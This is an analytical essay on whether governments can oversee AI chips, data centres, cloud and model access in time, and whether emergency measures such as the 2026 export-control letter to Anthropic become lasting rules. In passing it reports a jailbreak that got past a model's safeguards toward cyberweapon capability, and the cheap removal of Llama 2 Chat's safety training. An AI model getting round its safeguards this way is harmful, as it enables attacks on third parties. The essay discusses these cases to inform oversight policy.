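# Whether governments can oversee AI infrastructure in time, and whether emergency measures become lasting rules

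## AI infrastructure and the legal tools for overseeing it

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models, the data centres that house the chips, the electricity that powers them, and the cloud services through which customers rent them. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because only a few organisations can assemble the computing power they need. Governments have begun to act on every part of this infrastructure. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, Texas officials have paused data-centre projects, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered one developer, Anthropic, to cut off foreign access to two of its models. Officials took some of these steps through published rules and others through hastily written letters and directives. This raises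 the questions of whether governments can act soon enough to matter, and whether their hasty measures become lasting law.

### The layers and who holds them

The AI supply chain begins with chip design. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest, according to *AI chip production*, a dataset that the research institute Epoch AI compiled in January 2026. These companies send their designs to foundries, factories that make chips to order. TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest foundry company, with a record 72.5 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent, according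 to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover contract chips of every kind, including those for phones, so they are only a loose measure of TSMC's hold on AI chips. Further up the chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. Parts of a supply chain like these are called chokepoints, because so few parties hold them that whoever controls them can control what depends on them.

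Finished chips go into data centres, where five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holding at around 5 million "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it in raw speed.

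Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). No company dominates the power supply the way TSMC dominates chip fabrication. In the United States, local utilities sell the power, grid operators run the transmission network, and state and federal commissions regulate them. A large new data centre has to join an interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to connect to the grid. A state authority with no control over chips can therefore still delay the data centres that would house them.

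Cloud companies rent out computing power over a network. This gives customers remote access, meaning that they can use chips in someone else's data centre without possessing them. Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year before, and about a third of the market was specific to AI. Amazon took 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to the Synergy Research figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten providers with 3 per cent, and that Anthropic, also an AI developer, entered with 2.

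The last layer is access to the models, and the companies that control it mostly do not own the chips their models run on. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic primarily from Amazon and Google. Customers usually send requests to a model and get answers back, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the servers. The developer can therefore cut a customer off within hours. Developers of open-weight models, however, publish the weights, and nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

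Concentration makes a regulator's task simpler because there are few parties to instruct, but each layer offers a different kind of control. Limiting chip sales affects what companies can train in later years but does little about models already in use. Cutting access works at once but leaves the developer with its chips, staff and weights. Data-centre rules also apply to much besides frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of what Google and Meta own, for instance, runs advertising and recommendation systems.

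### What meaningful oversight requires

Oversight is meaningful when a government can learn what is happening, judge it, intervene in time to change it, and keep doing so over the years. For a data centre, learning means finding out who owns the chips and who rents them. Judging requires standards for telling dangerous uses from ordinary ones, and people who can apply them. Intervening requires legal authority and practical leverage over the company concerned. Sustaining oversight requires that governments can still do all of this as officials and chips are replaced.

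Ownership figures give governments only part of the information they need to oversee AI infrastructure. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports. It leaves out smuggled chips, and its ownership data do not show which country a company's chips are in. An official with only these data would know roughly who owns the world's AI computing power but very little about how anyone uses it.

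A government can also have one of the four abilities without the rest. In June 2026, the US government was able to stop two Anthropic models quickly, before it had any settled way to judge them. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and within hours the company had withdrawn both models from every user because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. Officials and the company disagreed on whether the flaw behind the order was grave or minor, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter as "standardless."

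### The legal tools, from slowest to fastest

American officials can choose among seven main instruments. The times below are rough guides, and a crisis can shorten any of them.

| Tool | Who issues it | Usual time | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor | Months to years | Everyone within its terms | The legislature, by a new statute; courts, on constitutional grounds |
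| Notice-and-comment rule | An agency with authority from a statute | Often a year or more | Everyone within its terms | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts |
| Interim final rule | An agency that the law excuses from taking comments first | Weeks or months to draft; can take effect on publication | Everyone within its terms | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | The president | Days to months to draft; usually takes effect on signature | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute or the constitution allows it | The president or a successor; Congress; courts |
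| Is-informed letter | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office | Days; takes effect on receipt | The company it names | BIS; Congress; courts, within narrow limits |
| Governor's directive | A state governor | Days | State agencies under the governor, and through them companies that need their approval | The governor or a successor; the state legislature; courts |
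| Voluntary agreement | Officials and companies together | As long as the parties take to agree | Only those who sign, usually without legal force | Any party, by leaving |

Under the ordinary procedure, notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public comments before the rule takes effect. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency considers comments afterwards. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed a rule on chips and remote access for public inspection on 16 November 2026, put it into force three days later, on 19 November, and will take comments until 19 January 2027.

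The is-informed letter is faster still. BIS writes to a company that a particular export now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect once the company is informed. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before anyone considered using them on an AI model. Congress exempted most of what BIS does under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the ordinary statutes on rulemaking procedure and judicial review, so the bureau can act without inviting public comment and a company has few grounds to challenge it in court.

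Executive orders and governors' directives are narrower than they look because they are addressed mainly to officials. A president can tell agencies to write rules or to stop buying from a company, and a governor can tell a state agency to withhold a permit. Either needs authority from a statute or a constitution to command a private company directly. A voluntary agreement requires no such authority, but it depends on the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to restrain.

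Most of these tools are fast because fewer people have to agree to them. A statute must pass two chambers, whether in Congress or in nearly any state legislature, while a single office can issue a letter. That office can withdraw the letter just as easily, and a successor can revoke an executive order on their first day in office. Of the fast tools, only the interim final rule is harder to reverse, because the agency must issue another rule to repeal it. It also binds a whole industry at once.

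### When a measure counts as a durable rule

An emergency measure is one that a government takes outside the ordinary lawmaking process because of urgency and presents as temporary. It has become a durable rule when it meets four tests:

- It is general. It applies to every company that meets stated criteria, not to one that an official has picked out.
- It is published, so that a company can read it before having to obey it and outsiders can check how officials apply it.
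- It is legally grounded. A statute or constitution gives its author the power to make it, and it can withstand a challenge in court.
- It survives. The next officeholder keeps it and goes on enforcing it, and it outlasts the crisis that prompted it.

An is-informed letter fails the first test by design, and usually the second. More formal measures tend to fail the fourth. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain models. The rule was general and published. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it. The text remained on the books without effect for eighteen months until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster. A few parts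 survived, including the worldwide scope of a provision that extends US control to certain foreign-made chips.

Applying the tests includes checking whether a rule is still enforced, because enforcement can stop while the text stays on the books. A measure can also last only in part, so it makes sense to ask which provisions lasted as well as whether the whole measure did. The November 2026 rule is general and published, but no later administration has yet had the chance to keep or drop it.

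### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology law call the worry that oversight will come too late the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he makes the stronger claim that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he argues, some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others get no meaningful oversight.

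American statutes can outlast the scientific beliefs behind them. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later found traces of carcinogens in almost all food, but the courts held agencies to the statute's wording, and Congress did not change it until 1996. Courts also have trouble with old facts. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

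Chip rules often rely on numerical thresholds, which can become outdated as computing capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an amount of computing power equal to 1 per cent of the world's total would be less than 0.1 per cent of it two years later. A threshold that covered only the largest operators when officials drafted it may therefore cover ordinary ones by the time they revise it.

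Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's function to keep up with new developments. His view has some merit, because law that changes slowly gives people stable expectations, and a rule that comes too early can lock in an inferior technology.

That last danger is half of the dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold together. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage: "By the time these consequences are apparent,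 control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 people could still have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. These effects became clear only later, when hardly anyone could change them.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge attributed the difficulty of changing a mature technology to interdependence. Other technologies come to rely on it, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political cause, the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Both causes apply to a data centre, because once it is built, power contracts, loans, jobs and tax receipts depend on it.

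The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different remedies, though writers sometimes treat them as one problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on a technology-policy blog, treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. A legislature that could pass a good law in a week would solve the pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know early on which law was good. Tools such as the is-informed letter speed up government action but don't help officials work out which action to take.

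Collingridge's own remedy was to give up on prediction and prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He also advised keeping options open. In his view, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. The AI industry fits the second description, so the concentration that gives governments their chokepoints also makes the industry hard to redirect.

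Croy objects that the remedy still depends on prediction. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because most technologies are neither wholly unknown nor permanently fixed, and reliable predictions become possible gradually. If he is right, the main question for AI is how fast governments can learn while they can still act cheaply.

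The remedy also conflicts with durability, because a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to abandon. Yet one that is hard to abandon may end up like the 1958 ban on additives. One way to ease the conflict is to put the authority and procedure, which are meant to last, in a statute and require an agency to set the thresholds and revise them on a schedule.

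## Four views on whether governments can keep up

Most people who write about AI policy accept that the technology changes faster than the law, but they disagree about what governments should do. One camp wants governments to rely on voluntary cooperation and existing laws. Another holds that chips and data centres give governments lasting leverage over AI, however fast the models improve. Officials in the Trump administration have defended acting first, under export-control or emergency powers, and settling the rules afterwards. Their critics answer that only a statute that sets standards can last and treat companies alike. Some of the people named below belong to more than one camp.

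### Voluntary cooperation and existing law

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI "czar", argues for voluntary cooperation mainly because it avoids delay. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release. Early drafts provided for 90 days of access, but the final text reduced this to a maximum of 30. Sacks called the change "a game changer", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, because laboratories could now comply without postponing a release. He said the order applied to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version.

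People who share this position doubt that officials can write good rules in time. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would rather let the companies "define reasonable boundaries". People who hold this view also expect developers to be careful out of self-interest. Winter and Bullock reject a market-only approach in *Radical Optionality*, but they grant that a catastrophic failure would damage a developer's reputation and provoke regulation. Much of the necessary law also already exists. When four federal agencies announced in 2023 that they would use existing laws against AI-assisted fraud and discrimination, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

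The economic part of the case owes much to Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst known for defending "permissionless" innovation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite his argument that digital technology has driven growth largely because people can compute without asking permission. Burdens on access to computing power could therefore slow growth. The paper also cites his worry that control over computing would concentrate political power. Thierer had earlier applied similar reasoning to ride-hailing and home-sharing companies. Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, lists a 2014 paper Thierer co-wrote among works proposing that stronger self-regulation could replace traditional rules for such companies.

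Loesel (2026) warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses China as his example. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to public AI services. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model's answers suited them ideologically, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel expects officials in Washington to be tempted to do the same. If a developer needs an administration's approval before it can earn revenue, that administration can ask for safeguards against cyberweapons this year, and the next can question the developer about answers that disagree with federal policy. He prefers to keep using the Center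 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement since 2024. He says this requires no new law.

Holders of this view disagree about informal pressure. Sacks praised the voluntary order and, eleven days after it, defended the letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Loesel objects even to a compulsory review before release. Kevin Frazier, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposed with a co-author that laboratories share new models with CAISI a few weeks early. But in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) condemned the letter and asked Congress for a governance framework. He therefore favours voluntary testing but does not think existing law is enough.

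Pressure from governments can also make it hard to tell whether a company's cooperation is voluntary. In *Chokepoints*, a study of how governments use economic means for geopolitical ends, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues try to measure "threats that induce compliance without formal action" as well as the measures that governments actually take. A developer that shares its model with officials who can also restrict its exports may be cooperating willingly or avoiding punishment, and an outsider would see the same behaviour either way.

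Critics of self-regulation point to its record. Brookings argues that governments let online platforms write their own rules for two decades, and that lost privacy, concentrated markets and misinformation followed. Winter and Bullock argue more generally that the gravest risks of AI, such as those to national security, fall mostly on people outside the company that creates them, and that markets handle such harms poorly.

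Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the related idea that countries must give up safety rules to win a race with China. He says this idea assumes that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that the resulting lead makes the country safer. He disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He disputes the second by citing a pilot of the US government's AI risk framework, in which 67 per cent of participants found that it streamlined their work, and a study in which financial start-ups raised 15 per cent more money after joining a regulator's supervised testing scheme. These last two figures are weak support for compulsory rules, because the risk framework is voluntary and companies choose to apply to such schemes.

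China's own rules are better evidence that oversight need not stop progress. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese developers had filed more than 700 large models with the authorities by the end of 2025, each after a security assessment, while the industry kept moving fast. Loesel cites the same system as a warning. Both uses are fair, because the Chinese case suggests that an industry can move fast with review before release, but also that officials will use the review for purposes other than safety.

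Voluntary cooperation can bring officials information quickly and cheaply, but they have no recourse if a company disagrees and refuses. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused in June, and the administration turned to compulsion within days.

### Physical chokepoints

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest statement of the claim that hardware lets governments keep hold of AI. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They start from the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, which they call "compute", along with the skilled people who combine them. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone with a copy can make another. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to an encryption method called RSA. Chips are physical objects, and the authors give them four properties that make control easier:

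- Detectability. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in one place. The authors cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the class above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by disconnecting it. Nobody else can use the same computing power at the same time.
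- Quantifiability. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the bandwidth between them.
- Concentrated supply. A few companies dominate the key steps of production, and newcomers cannot add supply quickly. The machines that print the finest chip patterns took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The authors argue that these properties would let governments do three things. Governments could see who is able to build powerful models, for instance by making cloud companies report very large training runs. They could steer computing power towards uses they favour. And they could enforce rules by cutting off violators' access to computing power. The more drastic proposals include chips that stop working when a digital licence expires and a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties would have to operate together, like the locks on nuclear weapons.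 The authors call the switch speculative and disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

Most product law deals with harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues argue that AI needs controls earlier, during training. Running a single copy of a trained model takes relatively little computing power, so regulators could not find every copy. Thieves might also steal the model's weights. Some harms spread well beyond the place where someone uses the model. A design for a new pathogen, for example, can go anywhere. During training, the activity is still large and visible.

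Controls of this kind would leave nearly all computing unaffected. The authors estimate that high-end AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The authors say renting enough computing power to reach that threshold would have cost at least $100 million. But their own inputs give about $520 million, based on chips that can perform 990 trillion operations a second, run at 30 per cent of that speed and rent for $5.60 an hour. The $100 million figure matches the cost of training GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations. At either price, the threshold would not have affected individuals, university laboratories or start-ups.

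The argument applies only partly to electricity. Power stations and grid connections are hard to hide and easy to meter, and they take years to build. But the power supply has no equivalent of TSMC, and a connection that one state refuses may be available in another.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the chokepoints become less effective over time. Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance, and each dollar buys more of them. Better communication between sites may also let developers split a training run among smaller data centres. Others will therefore be able to build capabilities that only the largest companies can build today.

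One answer is to distinguish absolute from relative capability. On this view, the computing power needed to match this year's best model will fall, but the amount needed to build next year's best model will rise as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. A few very large users of computing power would then remain at the frontier, and a regulator could find them.

That answer works for dangers that appear first at the frontier, but not for those that arise at a fixed level of ability, which more and more people can reach. Some of those levels already take little computing power to reach. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Researchers used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model made by Meta. The paper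 concludes that progress "will over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms", and that societies should use the most powerful computers to prepare defences in the meantime. It therefore supports only a temporary advantage at a moving frontier, though some readers take it to support lasting control.

Heim soon narrowed the claim further. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), he and Leonie Koessler recommended using the amount of computation used in training as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They advised against letting it alone determine what a developer must do.

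Others doubt that the hold exists even now. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the American controls on chip exports "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that three years of restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry whose models are now at or near the frontier. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But customers on that one platform choose models for price as well as ability, and their choices don't reveal how much further Chinese developers would have got with unrestricted chips.

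A defender of compute governance can also reply that keeping chips from a rival, which Sastry and colleagues themselves call blunt, is only one use of the chokepoints. A government that fails to stop China from training good models might still know who is training what in its own data centres. Graylin and Rosenwasser also object that a deployed model is not like enriched uranium because hundreds of millions of people depend on it, but this objection applies to switching models off, not to controlling chips.

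### Acting first and writing the rule afterwards

The administration defended its June letter to Anthropic as a response to an emergency. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that it could make a cyberweapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw. An unnamed senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

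If the danger is real and the company will not act, a rule that takes a year to write comes too late. Officials could also undo the letter quickly, a quality Collingridge looked for in a decision, but some of its effects remained. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that customers abroad learned from the episode that access to American models can vanish overnight, and that the later reversal did not restore their trust.

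This covers only the decision to act first. Scholars of temporary law have thought much more about what should come afterwards, and Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) gives the main American account. If Congress does nothing, a permanent law continues and a temporary one ends. Repealing a permanent law or renewing a temporary one requires both chambers and the president to agree, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Agreement is hard to get in Congress, so this small difference in drafting can decide whether a policy survives.

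Gersen sees two kinds of benefit in temporary laws. First, an expiry date gives lawmakers an occasion to use what they have learned since passing them, and lets them try a policy without committing to it for good. He thinks temporary laws therefore suit newly recognised risks, about which early judgements are often wrong. Second, temporary laws strengthen the legislature, because the executive must come back to it for renewal. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress, saying that without an expiry date a president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a tax.

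The idea goes back to the founding of the United States. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist* 26 because it would force legislators to debate the army regularly and vote on it in public, giving the opposition a chance to warn the public at each vote. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and then renew it with less care, in which case a bad policy could last as long as if the law had been permanent.

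Ranchordás, a professor of constitutional and administrative law, goes further and wants some rules to be experiments. She defines an experimental regulation as a temporary rule that applies at first to a small group or area and ends with an evaluation. Regulators try the rule, watch the technology and its side effects, and then revise. She writes that uncertainty is no excuse "to regulate in the dark" or to put off prompt action while waiting for more information. Where a technology is not yet mature, she instead suggests a "sunrise clause", under which a rule takes effect only once certain conditions hold. In response to the charge that temporary rules leave people unsure of the law, she argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some short-term uncertainty may be necessary for laws to still fit society later.

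Neither scholar's theory justifies the June letter. Gersen writes about temporary laws that a legislature passes and that make the executive return to it, but the executive issued the letter without Congress. Ranchordás's experiments start small and end with an evaluation, and in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) she asks for them to be designed more transparently and objectively. The letter took effect at full scale, and officials did not publish the standard behind it. In a blog post, *The Innovation State* (2015), she recommends experiments that favour innovation when regulators are unsure which rules are best. She expressly excludes cases where they are unsure about the risks to public health or safety, and the dispute over Fable 5 was about a safety risk.

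Their work does support a temporary measure with an end date and a review, but even that has critics. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* suggests one reason. Its model implies that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law to which the country would return, not on the merits of the temporary policy. Suppose that Congress passed a two-year licensing scheme for frontier models, and that nothing would replace it. The scheme would lapse if a few pivotal legislators were content to have none, and be renewed if they were not, however well or badly it had worked.

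The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the laws that governments passed during the Covid-19 pandemic, when sunset clauses were in great demand as a safeguard. The foundation finds that a clause's effect depends on whether someone properly reviews the law before the expiry date, which is close to Ranchordás's position. An expiry date is therefore not enough by itself, and a legislature has to decide in advance who will do the review and what they will be able to see.

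### A statute with standards

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had a plausible legal basis for the letter to Anthropic, but he objects to how it used its authority. If Washington means to treat frontier models as assets that it can switch on and off, he argues, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". A company would then know beforehand what makes a model too dangerous, who judges the evidence and how it can respond. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

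Frazier, who often writes with Rozenshtein, judges the letter by four principles of the rule of law. Publicity means that people can know the rules that govern them, and the public learned of this decision from Anthropic. Prospectivity means that people can adjust their conduct before a rule applies. Legality limits officials to powers they clearly have, and Frazier is more doubtful than Rozenshtein that the letter meets this principle. Generality requires officials to treat like cases alike.

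The charge of favouritism concerns generality. Amazon's researchers had found the flaw, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). When Jassy then spoke to the treasury secretary, he stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. The letter named only two models, both from Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that by 1 July the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That weakens the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic alone, but it still leaves the restrictions without a standard. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that lifting the restriction might come down to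 an "attitude fix", a requirement that a company cannot plan for.

J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, sees these events as part of a wider pattern. He builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on networks of money and information. Farrell explains in *Weaponized Interdependence* that such networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few points carry most of the traffic. States with legal authority over those points can use them to coerce others. In Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath argues that the second Trump administration governs at home in much the same way. He calls this the "Chokepoint State", a government that increasingly organises its administrative powers around control of such points "in order to reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

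Heath's argument does not depend on compulsion, since he was writing about the voluntary order of June. Under the order, officials use secret criteria to decide which models to examine, and they and the developers choose which "trusted partners" get early access. The order does not define a trusted partner. Heath argues that large developers who are confident of their access to the White House can gain more by influencing how officials use their discretion than they would from a comprehensive law, and that they can present themselves as responsible while keeping competitors out. Smaller companies have to seek favour, and he cites a law firm that, within a day of the order, was urging clients to approach the agencies and position themselves to become trusted partners.

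Arrangements that depend on favour are also fragile. Heath concedes that the order "may come to nothing", since many of the administration's initiatives begin loudly and then fade. But he warns that a statute making the same process compulsory would only lock in insiders' advantages. His analysis therefore supports Rozenshtein's call for standards more than it supports legislation as such, because a law that required companies to obtain approval but left the criteria to officials would have the same flaw.

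Brookings has a related worry that licensing protects companies that already hold licences, because a newcomer must satisfy the licensing authority before it can compete for customers. Brookings was not surprised that large developers asked for licensing in 2023. Loesel would add that the next administration inherits any chokepoint created by statute. Others object that Congress is slow and that its laws go out of date, as the 1958 ban on food additives did.

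Winter and Bullock try to answer the objection about speed with a proposal they call radical optionality. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. That includes powers to gather information, protection for whistleblowers, facilities for testing models, and definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They reason that skilled staff and working institutions take years to assemble, so a government that begins only when the danger is "unmistakable" will probably have missed its best chance. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, since companies would have little to comply with at first.

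The "flexible authorities" in this proposal could be abused, because an agency that can change its definitions quickly can also change them to suit a friend of the president. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a statute could limit regulators of computing power. It could, for example, list the information they may demand and the companies they may regulate, and require public comment, access to the courts and internal inspectors. They would also have the agency review its thresholds every year. They admit that such safeguards must leave room for changing technology, but they do not say how much.

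### Powers that outlast their emergencies

Rozenshtein and Heath worry that hasty measures will be arbitrary and then disappear, whereas the economic historian Robert Higgs worried that they would stay. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grew like a ratchet during the twentieth century. In each great crisis, above all the two world wars and the Depression, the public demanded action and the government took on new powers. Afterwards it gave up some of them but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis.

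Higgs gave several reasons. Governments hide the cost of emergency action by commanding people and goods instead of taxing and buying, so voters underestimate it. Agencies and statutes from one crisis remain available in the next. In 1933, for example, President Roosevelt relied on a law from the First World War to close the banks. Higgs considered the most important reason to be that people get used to what the government did and object less the next time.

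The ratchet is a claim about the growth of government as a whole, and it does not predict whether any one measure will last. Gersen notes that Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse.

Higgs's worry is compatible with Heath's because the power behind a measure can outlast the measure. The restriction on Fable 5 ended within weeks, but the claim that export law lets the government cut off access to a model remained. Officials could use that claim against the next company without asking Congress. A measure that is too brief to count as a durable rule can therefore still leave the government with more power than it had before. Export controls developed partly in this way, since Heath notes that they rested on emergency powers for much of their history.

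### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which timescale matters. Sacks thinks about a developer's release schedule, on which 90 days is a long time. The officials who wrote to Anthropic were thinking about an attacker, who might need only hours. Sastry and colleagues consider how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres, which is slow enough that even an ordinary rule can arrive in time. Winter and Bullock worry about how long governments need to hire staff and learn. The same procedure can be fast enough for one of these purposes and too slow for another, so any claim that law is too slow needs to specify what it must keep up with.

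People also disagree about whether the chokepoints will last. Governments have time to write careful rules as long as frontier models keep needing the most computing power and only a few companies make the chips. But if developers can match the frontier with fewer chips, chips rented abroad or Chinese-made chips, a government may lose its leverage before its rules are ready. Evidence that export controls failed to hold China back would not fully settle this, because officials might still be able to see and govern what happens in their own countries.

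The views also differ on what happens to temporary measures. Defenders of quick action expect an emergency measure to lead to a considered rule. Heath expects many such measures to fade away, and Higgs expects the underlying powers to accumulate. These predictions differ enough to test against earlier cases, if researchers check separately whether the measure ended, whether a general rule replaced it, and whether the government kept the power to do the same again.

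Finally, they differ over whether a standing law can be both quick and constrained. The safeguards that Frazier or Amodei wants (an outside assessment, stated reasons and a chance to reply) all take time, but some could come after the government has acted, as public comments do under an interim final rule. For example, a statute might let an official suspend a model at once on stated grounds, then require an independent assessment within days and end the suspension on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Loesel would still see a chokepoint that the wrong president could use. Rozenshtein would consider this better than a letter without standards, but only if officials used the new procedure instead of continuing to write letters because letters are easier.

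## How long rules take, and how late governments learn of incidents

The claim that law is too slow for AI depends on how fast each moves. Researchers have measured both speeds, though not exactly. Frontier models improve over months, data centres take months or years to build, and American rules and European statutes take from a year to more than a decade. Governments can do some things within hours, but only once they know about an incident.

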